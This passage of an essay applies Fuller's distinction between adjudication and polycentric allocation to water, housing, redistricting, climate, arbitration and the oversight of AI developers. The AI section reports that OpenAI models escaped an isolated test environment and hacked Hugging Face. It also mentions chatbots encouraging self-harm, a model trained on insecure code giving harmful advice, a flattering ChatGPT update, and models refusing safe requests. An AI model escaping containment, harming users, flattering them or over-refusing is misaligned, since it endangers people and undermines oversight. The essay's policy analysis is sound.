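In June the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). Such a threat gives a state reason to compromise only if the state expects the decision to hurt it. The plan that followed in August allows cuts to the Lower Basin of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, 40 per cent of its allotment. It provides only for voluntary savings from the Upper Basin, which the Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* puts at up to 200,000 acre-feet. If the upper states expected something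 like this, they had little reason to offer more. The Secretary could not easily have threatened both sides equally, because he has far less control over water use in the Upper Basin than over deliveries from Lake Mead.

The Interior Department (2026) ordered reductions of 1.25 million acre-feet a year for 2027 and 2028, and was willing to divide them as the three lower states had proposed.

| State | Normal annual share (acre-feet) | Reduction under the states' proposal | Part of share lost |
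|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |

Without that agreement Arizona would lose even more, because Congress gave California priority over Arizona's main canal in 1968. The threat therefore worked better on the lower states, at least until California's water agencies had to decide how to divide their 440,000 acre-feet of cuts. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had expected to give up half and the farm districts to give up the rest. KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) quotes Metropolitan's river manager, Bill Hasencamp, as saying that the state's negotiating board "got ahead of its contractors". Metropolitan offered to pay the farm districts, but they did not accept.

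Like the union officers with the wage fund, California's negotiators could promise a total but could not easily make their own side supply it. The Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, has old and well-protected rights, so it can refuse to contribute without showing that its refusal is good for the river. By 2 December, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026), the three states had sent the federal government a draft that did not include Imperial. Metropolitan's board had not approved the larger cut that Imperial's absence would probably require, and Arizona's legislature had yet to vote. The agreement is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Arizona's negotiator thinks the states could finish the details later.

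Nevada sued the Interior Department on 24 August, and Arizona asked to join in October. News From The States reports Nevada's claim that officials failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. A judge can decide this from the record, and if Nevada wins, the department will have to redo its plan. The suit does not ask the judge to allocate the river, but it may have made it harder for the states to agree. *Utah House speaker criticizes Nevada's Colorado River lawsuit* (Larsen, 2026) reports the speaker's complaint that the suit made a difficult situation more difficult. Nevada's own negotiator conceded that the talks had become a little more tense, though he also thought the states were "maybe 70%" of the way to a deal.

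Arizona could still sue the upper states in the Supreme Court. The compact forbids them to cause the flow past Lee Ferry, just below Lake Powell, to fall under 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. Officials of Arizona's canal authority say the flow has already fallen under that amount. The upper states answer that drought, not their own use, has reduced the river. Lawyers can argue about what "cause" means, and the Court could answer yes or no to whether the upper states caused the flow to fall that low.

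Either answer would be hard on one basin. The following figures ignore Mexico and evaporation and assume that the river keeps carrying 11.2 million acre-feet a year. If the upper states must let 7.5 million pass whatever the weather, they keep at most 3.7 million. If the upper states need not make up for drought and keep using 4.5 million, the lower states get 6.7 million and bear all of any further decline. A negotiated rule could divide each year's loss between them. James Eklund, formerly Colorado's negotiator, told KJZZ that such a case could take more than two decades and would still not produce a plan for managing the river. A ruling on the compact might still help the states bargain, because each basin can now hope that the Court would take its side.

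### Ordered to talk in Johannesburg

A South African court has ordered the parties to a lawsuit to negotiate. The city of Johannesburg wanted to evict more than 400 poor people from two inner-city buildings that it considered unsafe. A lower court refused to allow the eviction, but an appeal court permitted it and required the city to give temporary shelter to those who needed it. The occupiers appealed to the Constitutional Court in *Occupiers of 51 Olivia Road v City of Johannesburg*.

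Two days after the hearing in August 2007, the judges ordered both sides to "engage with each other meaningfully" in light of the constitution, the city's legal duties, and the residents' rights and duties. The two sides had to report back by early October, and by the end of that month they had agreed. The city would install toilets, water taps and fire extinguishers in the buildings at once, and later move the residents to other buildings in the inner city, where they would have basic services and protection from eviction. The Court approved the agreement in November.

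Justice Zak Yacoob gave the Court's reasons in February 2008. He held that a city must normally talk to people before it seeks an eviction that could leave them homeless, and that a judge should consider whether it has done so. The Court also ruled that residents commit no crime by ignoring the city's notice to leave unless a court has ordered them out. But it declined to review the city's housing plans for the estimated 67,000 people in other unsafe buildings. Whether the city may prosecute residents without a court order is a yes-or-no question, while deciding where to house 67,000 people is an allocation with interacting outcomes.

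Ordering the museums to negotiate over the Renoir would have taken nothing from either of them, because neither was entitled to it. Ordering an employee to negotiate over a week's vacation that his contract gives him would make him concede something to get what he is already entitled to. The occupiers were in between, because they had a right not to be put on the street without proper consideration, but no right to a particular room.

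A court can respect such a right by stating it first and leaving the parties to negotiate the rest. Suppose a family is entitled to temporary shelter, and the city offers it a month's rent in cash to leave. If the family is in debt and unsure of its right, it may accept and be homeless in five weeks. If a judge has already ruled that the city must provide shelter, the family can refuse the cash and still be housed. In *Olivia Road* the Constitutional Court ordered the city and the occupiers to negotiate before it explained the law. The occupiers were still fairly safe because they had good lawyers, they could fall back on the appeal court's order for shelter, and the Constitutional Court would examine any agreement. Tenants without those advantages could do much worse under the same order to negotiate.

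Yacoob also thought that secrecy would harm the process, and he expected the city to give the court a full account of the talks. A mediator in a wage dispute, by contrast, needs secrecy so that both sides will speak freely. Openness may make a settlement harder to reach, but a judge who has to check that the occupiers did not sign away their shelter needs to know what the city offered and why the occupiers accepted it.

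In the *Joe Slovo* case of 2009, the same court allowed the government to move about 20,000 people from a settlement near Cape Town to make way for new housing. It required the government to provide them with temporary homes and to reserve 70 per cent of the new houses for current and former residents. It then told the two sides to discuss the timetable and other details of the move, but the residents could no longer bargain over whether to leave. The government did not carry out the removal, and in 2011 the Court discharged its order.

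## Turning an allocation into a question a judge can answer

A judge who can't divide Mrs Timken's paintings can still decide whether two groups of them would sell for the same price. Legislators, judges and contract drafters often deliberately replace an allocation with a question like this, and the new question is sometimes a good one, though Fuller listed such substitution among the things that go wrong when a court takes on a polycentric task. Each method in the table gives a judge or arbitrator a question the parties can argue about, and leaves part of the allocation to somebody else.

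| Method | Original question | What the judge or arbitrator decides | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a rule in advance | Who should have the better job? | Does this worker meet the rule? | The rule, and how much good work there is |
| Measure one thing | Where should district boundaries run? | Do the districts have equal populations? | Which of the many equal maps to use |
| Set a floor | Who should cut emissions, and how? | Has the country cut enough in total? | Who makes the cuts |
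| Review the programme | Who should get a house? | Does the programme ignore people in desperate need? | Who gets a house, and when |
| Restrict the choice | What should each job pay? | Which of two proposals is better? | What the proposals contain |
| Divide and choose | Who gets which painting? | Did both sides follow the procedure? | The whole division |

### Posted jobs and existing grades

Promotions affect one another, because moving one worker leaves a gap that someone else must fill. Many American labour contracts avoid an open-ended choice about whom to promote. The company posts the vacancy, employees bid for it, and the job goes to the longest-serving bidder who can do it. A passed-over worker can then take a definite complaint to an arbitrator. He has to show that he bid in time, has served longer than the winner, and can do the work.

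The General Electric dispute shows another way to narrow the question. The union asked an arbitrator to decide only whether the four men's present duties already belonged in a higher grade, not who deserved promotion. The trial judge thought that moving them would create a new classification, which the contract did not let an arbitrator do. Fuller replied that the union and the company had already created the higher grade, and that the arbitrator would only decide whether the men's work fitted it. But he considered setting pay rates for newly created jobs a polycentric task.

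Reclassifying one draftsman also doesn't displace another, since a plant can have any number of people in a grade. But Fuller warned that such an award may set a precedent that upsets practices the arbitrator knows nothing about elsewhere in the plant.

Both rules can distribute jobs badly. Under the first, a worker who can barely manage the posted job beats a newcomer who would excel at it. Under the classification rule, a draftsman can claim the higher grade only if his supervisor has already given him difficult drawings, so an equally skilled colleague who gets only easy ones has no claim. The company can also avoid paying the higher rate by no longer assigning difficult drawings. The arbitrator's question is simple partly because supervisors have already made the most important choices without a hearing.

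### Equal populations and partisan maps

By the early 1960s Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts for about sixty years. Jefferson County, with more than 600,000 people, elected one state senator, and so did Lowndes County, with about 15,000. Karst, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, reports that voters brought lawsuits in more than thirty states after *Baker v. Carr*, and that the Supreme Court decided six of the cases on one day in 1964, ruling against the state in each.

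In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court described the right at stake as "individual and personal in nature", which allowed a voter to argue the case without saying where any district boundary should go. A voter in Jefferson County, Alabama, could use the census to show that his vote for state senator counted for about a fortieth of a Lowndes County voter's. According to the Rose Institute's *Reynolds v. Sims*, the Court allowed states some deviation from equality to give local governments a voice. It also accepted that following local boundaries might discourage gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour a party or group.

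An equal-population rule alone does little to prevent gerrymandering. Suppose a state has 500,000 voters, 300,000 of whom support Party A. Each of the three maps below divides the voters into five districts of exactly 100,000.

| Map | Party A's votes in each district (thousands) | Seats for Party A | Seats for Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 80, 80, 80, 30, 30 | 3 | 2 |
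| 3 | 78, 78, 48, 48, 48 | 2 | 3 |

Roberts (2019) describes in *Rucho v. Common Cause* how Maryland redrew its Sixth District after the 2010 census. The state needed to remove only about 10,000 people to equalise populations, but the Democratic legislature moved roughly 360,000 voters out and 350,000 others in. At the next election the Democrats won the seat, which a Republican had held for nearly two decades.

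The rule also excludes some compromises that voters want. In 1962 Coloradans approved a plan that gave sparsely populated regions extra weight in one chamber of the legislature. The plan won a majority in every county, but the Supreme Court struck it down on the day it decided *Reynolds*. That result is defensible because a majority should not be able to vote away a person's equal vote, but the judges had chosen a different standard from the one Colorado's voters preferred.

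*Rucho* also concerned North Carolina, where Republican legislators had told their mapmaker to aim for ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones. Roberts, writing for a majority of five, found several incompatible ideas of what makes a map fair. Fairness might mean close contests, seats in proportion to votes, or respect for traditional criteria such as keeping communities together. In the table, Map 2 gives the parties seats in proportion to their votes, but no district is close. If every district were close, a small lead across the state could win one party nearly all the seats. Roberts wrote that equal population was "relatively easy to administer as a matter of math", but that the Constitution provided no such measure of partisan fairness.

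Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the Court could decide the case without knowing the ideal number of seats for each party. An expert had used a computer to draw 3,000 maps using North Carolina's own criteria, apart from partisan advantage. All of them would have elected at least one more Democrat than the actual map. *Dirty Thinking About Law and Democracy in Rucho v. Common Cause* sides with Kagan and argues that the majority distorted the plaintiffs' claim.

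Kagan had the better argument about extreme maps. A judge can find that a map is far outside the normal range without deciding exactly where the range ends, much as an arbitrator can find a dismissal plainly unjust under a "just cause" clause. But her method doesn't settle closer cases, and someone has to choose the criteria the computer uses. State courts remain free to apply their own constitutions. North Carolina's highest court struck down a map for partisan bias in 2022, then reversed itself in 2023 after an election changed its membership, which suggests that the standard was not very stable.

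The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) extended the effect of *Rucho* to claims of racial discrimination under the Voting Rights Act. Challengers who want another district with a black majority must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that achieves all the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones, as well as the existing map does. The Court reasoned that computers can generate thousands or millions of maps, so challengers can easily find a suitable one if one exists.

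This resembles a lawsuit over a car door in form, since the plaintiff proposes one alternative design, but here the defendant chooses most of the tests that the alternative must pass. Louisiana wanted to protect Republican incumbents, and most of its black voters support Democrats, so a map with another black-majority district would probably fail even if it kept towns together and gave districts equal populations. Kagan complained that states can now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power", according to the news site NOTUS.

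Partisan complaints can be presented as racial ones, and the majority wanted to stop that. But the new test leaves very little room for a genuine racial complaint where race and party largely coincide. It also requires judges to predict how an incumbent would do under an alternative map, in order to check whether the map protects her. Roberts had thought this kind of prediction too uncertain for judges.

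### A floor for Dutch emissions

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague, relying on tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm, ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. Theil observes that a government facing dangerous air pollution has many options, from restricting traffic to changing how the country produces energy. The Dutch court set only the total reduction and left the choice of measures to the government.

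An appeal court upheld the order in 2018, but based it on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch Supreme Court agreed in December 2019. The order's figure came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body. In the report's most ambitious scenario, developed countries would cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. The courts chose the lowest figure in the range, so the government could cut emissions by more than that but not less.

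The two sides could argue about whether 25 per cent was necessary and whether existing policies would achieve it. But even the total interacted with decisions elsewhere. Dutch power stations that burn less coal need fewer permits in the European Union's emissions market, and the state argued that companies abroad could use the spare ones. The courts rejected this objection, and by then the EU had changed its market to withdraw some surplus permits.

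The report's range also applied to developed countries as a group. If two countries with equal emissions cut them by 15 and 35 per cent, their combined cut is 25 per cent. So when the courts treated 25 per cent as a minimum for the Netherlands, they were deciding part of an allocation among countries. The Supreme Court answered that each country must do its part, and that the state had not adequately explained why a smaller cut would be enough for the Netherlands. This answer is reasonable because the government had earlier aimed for 30 per cent. It would be less convincing against a country that had never accepted such a figure.

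The Netherlands narrowly met the target, with emissions in 2020 about 25.5 per cent below their 1990 level. The pandemic and a mild winter helped, and emissions rose again the next year. A temporary cut can satisfy a floor set for a single date as well as a lasting one can. The floor also doesn't protect the people who bear the cost, since the government could comply by closing a coal-fired power station or by imposing heavy costs on farmers.

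Courts have found it harder to set a floor for a single company. In 2021 the court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court reversed that order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no agreed percentage that applied to one company. It also thought competitors would sell other producers' fuel if Shell stopped reselling it.

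### The housing programme and Irene Grootboom

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve this over time. Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people living on a sports field near Cape Town after an eviction. Some of them had waited seven years for subsidised housing, and the area needed more than 200,000 additional homes. If a court had awarded them houses, it would have moved them ahead of others on the waiting list.

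In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court asked whether the state's housing programme was reasonable. It found that the programme was building permanent homes but did nothing for people who had no shelter in the meantime. Both sides could present evidence on that point, and the ruling did not decide who should get the next house.

Some lawyers had urged the court to define a "minimum core", a basic level of housing that anyone could demand at once. According to Mbazira's *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights*, the judges refused because needs vary and they lacked the information to set one minimum for everyone. Some people need land, others need land and a house, and others need money, and needs also differ between cities and the countryside. Critics answer that a right without a minimum has no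 definite content, and that people who win these cases may not get the goods or services they need, as with Grootboom, who was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

The best reply is that the judgment also helped people who had not sued. In 2004 the government adopted a national programme for emergency housing. If the court had awarded houses only to the plaintiffs, it would have helped them sooner, but other families would have waited longer.

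A court that reviews a programme can also give claimants something definite. In the *Treatment Action Campaign* case of 2002, the government was restricting nevirapine, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies, to a few public test sites. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years. The Constitutional Court found the restriction unreasonable and ordered the government to lift it. As Mbazira notes, the Court also said in its judgment that courts are ill-suited to issues where their orders could have multiple social and economic consequences. The order was consistent with that caution because doctors at hospitals that could already test and counsel patients could start prescribing the drug without waiting for the government to build anything.

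Houses take longer to provide, and the critics are right that *Grootboom* left its plaintiffs too dependent on officials who had already failed them. The court could have required the government to report back on the new measures without deciding who would be housed first.

### Two proposals and no compromise

In a footnote to his labour paper, Fuller tells of a three-member arbitration board whose chairman wrote down what he considered a fair wage award and asked the other two members for their figures. The award would be whichever of their figures was closer to his own, and both members resigned.

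Fuller tells the story as a warning against being too clever. Yet in 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed a similar method, later known as final-offer arbitration. The arbitrator must adopt one side's proposal, not a compromise between the two. Several American states have used it for police officers and firefighters, who may not strike, and Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since 1974.

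The method is supposed to discourage extreme demands. If the parties expect an arbitrator to split the difference, a union that wants 5 per cent may ask for 10. If he can only choose one proposal, asking for 10 will probably lose. But the union still gains from asking for somewhat more than it expects the arbitrator to think fair. Suppose both sides expect his idea of a fair raise to follow a normal distribution, with an average of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The union wins if his figure is above the midpoint between the proposals. A higher demand brings it more if it wins, but raises the midpoint and so makes winning less likely. If both sides care only about the average result, these effects balance when

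union's demand − company's offer = 1 / f(m)

where f(m) is the probability density of the arbitrator's figure at its median. Here that makes the gap about 2.5 percentage points, so the company offers roughly 2.75 per cent and the union asks for 5.25. The less certain they are about the arbitrator, the farther apart they stay.

A wage scale shows why it matters whether the arbitrator chooses whole proposals or single items. In the plant with 10 welders, 20 crane drivers, 70 assemblers and a fund of 500 cents an hour, suppose the company proposes raises of 14, 11 and 2 cents for these groups, and the union proposes 7, 11 and 3. Each proposal uses the whole fund. If the arbitrator chooses separately for each job, he may give the welders the company's 14 cents and the assemblers the union's 3, which brings the total to 570. If he must choose a whole scale, the award will fit the fund, but he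 can't correct a bad item in the better proposal, and welders whom neither side represents well may lose under both.

Evidence on whether final-offer arbitration works as intended is mixed. Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom (1984) studied police pay disputes in New Jersey and found that unions won about two-thirds of the final-offer cases. They thought this was probably because the unions made more cautious offers, not because the arbitrators were biased. In laboratory experiments, Ashenfelter and three colleagues (1992) found that bargainers failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as when the arbitrator could choose any figure. The method may still produce more moderate awards, but this result counts against the claim that it makes people settle.

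Losing outright may also affect how people work. Alexandre Mas (2006) found that after New Jersey police lost in final-offer arbitration, arrest rates fell and reported crime rose, compared with places where the police had won. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened after a compromise award, but it suggests that the public can also be harmed when an arbitrator has to reject one side's whole proposal.

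### One divides and the other chooses

Fuller foresaw that a judge might be tempted to let one museum divide the Timken paintings and the other choose. Neither museum would then have to prove what any painting was worth to it. If the dividing museum can make two piles that it values equally, it is sure to get half the value by its own estimate. The choosing museum can get at least half by its own estimate if it takes the pile it prefers.

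The guarantee for the divider fails if the paintings can't be split into two groups of equal value. Suppose both museums value one painting at 10 and two others at 1 each. The divider's best option is to group the two less valuable paintings together. The chooser will then take the more valuable one, leaving the divider with 2 out of 12. A cash payment from the chooser could correct this, but the museums would have to agree on the amount or ask somebody to set it.

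Business partners use a version of this procedure when they separate. One names a price for a half share, and the other must buy or sell at that price. If they later go to court, a judge can check whether the first partner gave proper notice and whether the second answered in time. But the procedure works as intended only if both partners can afford to buy. If each half is worth $1 million and one partner knows that the other has no savings and cannot borrow, he can name $600,000, and the other will have to sell.

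A judge who imposed this method on the museums would also have to decide which of them divides. Choosing was better than dividing in the example with the Renoir, the Cézanne and the Bellows, so each museum might want to choose. Nothing in Mrs Timken's will gave either museum the right to choose, so the judge might as well toss a coin.

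## Sorting the decisions in the oversight of AI developers

In July 2026 OpenAI tested some of its AI models in a computer environment that it thought was isolated. The models reached the internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In November the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A court can decide whether OpenAI misled anyone, but it would have much more trouble deciding how fast OpenAI should develop its next model, because the right speed depends partly on what competitors do.

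The people who oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face both kinds of question. The table sorts eight of these questions. Fuller never considered AI, so the sorting and the choice of a suitable body to decide each question are inferences from his argument.

| Decision | Kind | Reason | Suitable body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a developer break a published safety commitment or a reporting duty? | Entitlement | One can compare its conduct with a text | A court or an independent tribunal |
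| Is a fine due under Article 101 of the EU AI Act? | Entitlement | The Act defines the breach, and fines lie on one scale | The European Commission, with appeal to the EU's Court of Justice |
| Does a developer owe damages to someone its model harmed? | Entitlement | The parties argue about a past event and a sum of money | A court |
| Must a developer change a model's design? | Mixed | The harm is a separate issue, but changing one behaviour can alter others | A court for liability, the developer or a regulator for the redesign |
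| How should a platform moderate what users post? | Mixed | One post is a separate issue, but filters and staffing affect all posts | An appeals body for posts, a regulator for the system |
| How fast may competing developers proceed? | Allocation | The right speed for each depends on the others | An agency with authority over all of them, or an agreement among them |
| Who may use restricted hacking capabilities? | Allocation | Giving one defender access changes the case for the next | An agency or the developer, under published criteria |
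| Who gets scarce computing power? | Allocation | Recipients draw on the same supply | A market, or an agency that sets a total |

### Promises and deadlines

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit serious risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions while public bodies check their claims. The company therefore makes the interacting choices, such as how to divide its testers between the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a court only has to decide whether the company followed its framework.

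One such dispute has already arisen. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and has not done so. OpenAI could answer that it did publish them, or that its promise did not cover these models. Both sides would know what to prove. But only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project has no right to a hearing on its complaint. Like an exhibitor who wants to address the judge at a livestock fair, it depends on the decision-maker's willingness to listen.

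A law that holds companies to their own commitments also gives them a reason to make those commitments vague. A promise to take appropriate steps, for example, is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for hacking ability before release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason to let companies write the technical details, but legislators still have to require commitments specific enough to check.

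Deadlines are easier to adjudicate. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that from January 2027 New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A company that learns of an incident at noon on Monday and reports it at noon on Friday is a day late in New York and 11 days early in California. Lawyers may argue about when the company learned of the incident, but whether it met the deadline doesn't depend on what any other developer reported.

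The law must also cover the incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's lawsuit relies on broader law and claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices. The fraud claim raises a definite issue because the parties can compare OpenAI's statements with its actions. Nuisance law gives less guidance on how much risk a company may take when it tests a model.

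OpenAI has itself asked for a clearer rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. With that amendment, a court could ask whether a developer had monitored a particular test.

The EU AI Act already provides a standard for fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently, or obstructed the Commission in certain ways, such as by refusing to supply documents. It then sets the amount according to the gravity and duration of the breach. The first is a yes-or-no question and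 the second a question of degree, as when a judge decides whether an employee was wrongly dismissed and how much back pay he is owed. The provider may respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission decides. Because the Commission both investigates and decides, it is less impartial than Fuller's judge, but the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A lawsuit over a chatbot's behaviour

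Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. Parents of teenagers who killed themselves have also sued AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed one mother to bring a product liability claim against Character.AI over defects in the app, but not over the ideas its chatbot expressed.

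Suppose a boy's parents claim that a chatbot encouraged his suicide and should have ended any conversation that mentioned the subject. The court can hear evidence about what he wrote, what the chatbot replied, and whether the replies contributed to his death. If the parents win, the court can set damages. It is harder for the court to judge whether the chatbot should end every conversation that mentions suicide, because the same model also talks to nurses, novelists, and people worried about a friend.

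Imagine 10,000 conversations that mention suicide, of which 100 are with people in immediate danger.

| Design | Dangerous replies among the 100 | Conversations cut short among the other 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Present design | 5 | 0 |
| End every conversation that mentions suicide | 0 | 9,900 |
| Add a separate program that detects danger and brings in a trained person | 1 | 200 |

Jurors who think only of the boy may prefer the second design, even though it would also cut off the 95 people in danger whom the present design answers safely. The parents would have a better case if they proposed the third design, which prevents four dangerous replies for every 200 unnecessary interruptions. The company could dispute those figures or argue that the interruptions do more harm than they seem to. A court can compare two whole designs, as it can with cars.

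Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that unclear liability rules could make models too cautious to discuss sensitive topics. They cite tests in which models refused plainly safe requests merely because the requests mentioned something sensitive. A verdict for the parents could have this effect on a model that was not at issue in the case.

Retraining a model can also change behaviour seemingly unrelated to the complaint. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure computer code began giving harmful advice on other subjects, and told a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but might have caused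 the problem when combined. Engineers can roughly predict how a heavier door will affect a car, but nobody can predict with much confidence how a retrained model will behave until someone has trained and tested it.

Some design changes avoid most of this difficulty because they don't change the model itself. A company can check users' ages, limit the length of a session, alert parents, or add the separate program in the table. Experts can test the addition on thousands of recorded conversations and count its mistakes, which costs less than crash-testing cars. Plaintiffs who propose such a change give a court a much more definite issue than those who demand a kinder model.

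The remedy matters too. The Associated Press reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made from the risky ones. A judge can order a company to stop making a false statement without managing the company, but an order that prescribed how ChatGPT should answer every distressed user would be much closer to a structural decree. In the states' suits, one judge might also require the model to keep a suicidal user talking until help arrives, while another required it to end the conversation. Each order could be sensible, but OpenAI could not comply with both using a single version of the model. It would be safer for judges to award damages or penalties, leave the redesign to the company, and later hear evidence on whether the danger has continued.

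R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* would limit the courts' role further. The institute, which favours light regulation, argues that lawsuits produce late and fragmentary guidance, and that courts should enforce standards written in advance by industry and government instead of inventing them. A written standard does make a case easier to argue. But the parents' claim concerns a death that has already happened, and a company should not escape liability because its industry has yet to write a standard. Even without one, the court can compare the two designs.

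### Single posts and whole platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that has heard appeals about individual posts since 2020. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post but may reject its advice on policy. In the European Union, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take similar disputes to certified private bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In both procedures, the dispute is usually about whether a post broke a rule. The user has a claim of entitlement even though the platform wrote the rule, and restoring one post does not require removing another.

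Articles 34 and 35 of the same Act deal with the system as a whole. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create, such as those to elections, children and fundamental rights, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These measures interact. For example, a platform that moves Portuguese-speaking reviewers from threats to medical misinformation will miss more threats in Portuguese.

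Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawyers had focused too much on individual posts. They pictured moderation as a series of small court cases and so demanded more notices, reasons and appeals. In her view, platforms make their most important decisions before any appeal, when they design automated filters, rank posts and assign staff, and appeals concern only a few unrepresentative cases. She proposed requiring platforms to publish plans, submit to audits, and separate the staff who enforce rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying.

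The scale of moderation supports her. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules on content every day. The Board observed that even if 99 per cent of these were correct, there would be a million mistakes a day. It decides a few dozen cases a year. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, make a related criticism of applying platform law to AI, because individual rights to contest decisions leave little room to challenge a system's combined effects. (They also call for "polycentric" governance, in the Ostroms' sense of the word.)

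Appeals can also mislead a regulator about how well a filter works. Suppose users of a platform post 10,000 threats a day. On a lenient setting, the platform's filter removes 6,000 of them and 2,000 harmless posts. On a strict setting, it removes 9,000 threats and 20,000 harmless posts. An appeals body could correctly restore all 20,000 harmless posts and conclude that the filter was too strict, while learning little about the extra 3,000 threats it removed, because the people those threats targeted have nothing to appeal. Whoever chooses the setting has to weigh 18,000 more wrongful removals against 3,000 fewer threats, and then do the same for other languages and other rules that rely on the same reviewers.

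Kate Klonick, another scholar of online speech, objected in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that Douek had attacked a simplified view that researchers in the field did not hold. If she is right, Douek's criticism applies more to the remedies that companies and legislators have adopted than to the research.

The Oversight Board's record provides a better defence of appeals, because one appeal exposed a fault in Meta's automated moderation. The case, among the Board's first, concerned a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which a filter had removed for nudity. Meta restored the post before the Board ruled, but the Board still took the case and recommended that Meta improve its detection of text in images. Meta did so, and over 30 days in early 2023 the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the filter would previously have removed. The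 correction interacted little with other decisions because it gave reviewers only about 83 more posts a day. However, the Board could only recommend the correction, and Meta decided what to change.

Appeals and system-wide duties therefore work best together. If users win 60 per cent of appeals in Portuguese and 20 per cent in other languages, a regulator has reason to examine the Portuguese filter, but not enough evidence to say what is wrong with it.

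The duties in Articles 34 and 35 give no user a claim, so someone still has to protect the individual user. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) argues that European digital law uses the language of rights mainly to manage risk and keep institutions stable. This fits Articles 34 and 35, which treat fundamental rights as one thing a platform must assess. It fits Article 21 less well, because that article lets a user argue for the return of her own post.

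AI developers could divide their decisions in the same way. If a developer closed a customer's account, the customer could appeal to an outside body, while a regulator could examine how the developer's filters affect everyone.

### How fast competitors may go

The pace of AI development is the clearest example of an allocation in the table. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause for six months to improve their safeguards. If only one pauses, the other gains customers and rushes out a model with weaker safeguards. The table gives invented figures for the chance of a serious accident.

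| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 10% | 12% |
| A pauses | 12% | 4% |

A court that considers A alone, while B continues, should let A continue, because pausing only A would raise the risk from 10 to 12 per cent. For the same reason, a court that considers B alone, while A continues, should let B continue. Both rulings are correct on the evidence, but together they leave the risk at 10 per cent when a joint pause would cut it to 4. More evidence about A's own safeguards would not show that a joint pause is safer.

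A judge could hear both companies on all four combinations. But if six companies can each choose among four speeds, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, and some developers may be in countries where the judge has no authority. People also disagree about how much risk to accept in return for earlier medicines and other benefits, so the judge would have no agreed standard to apply.

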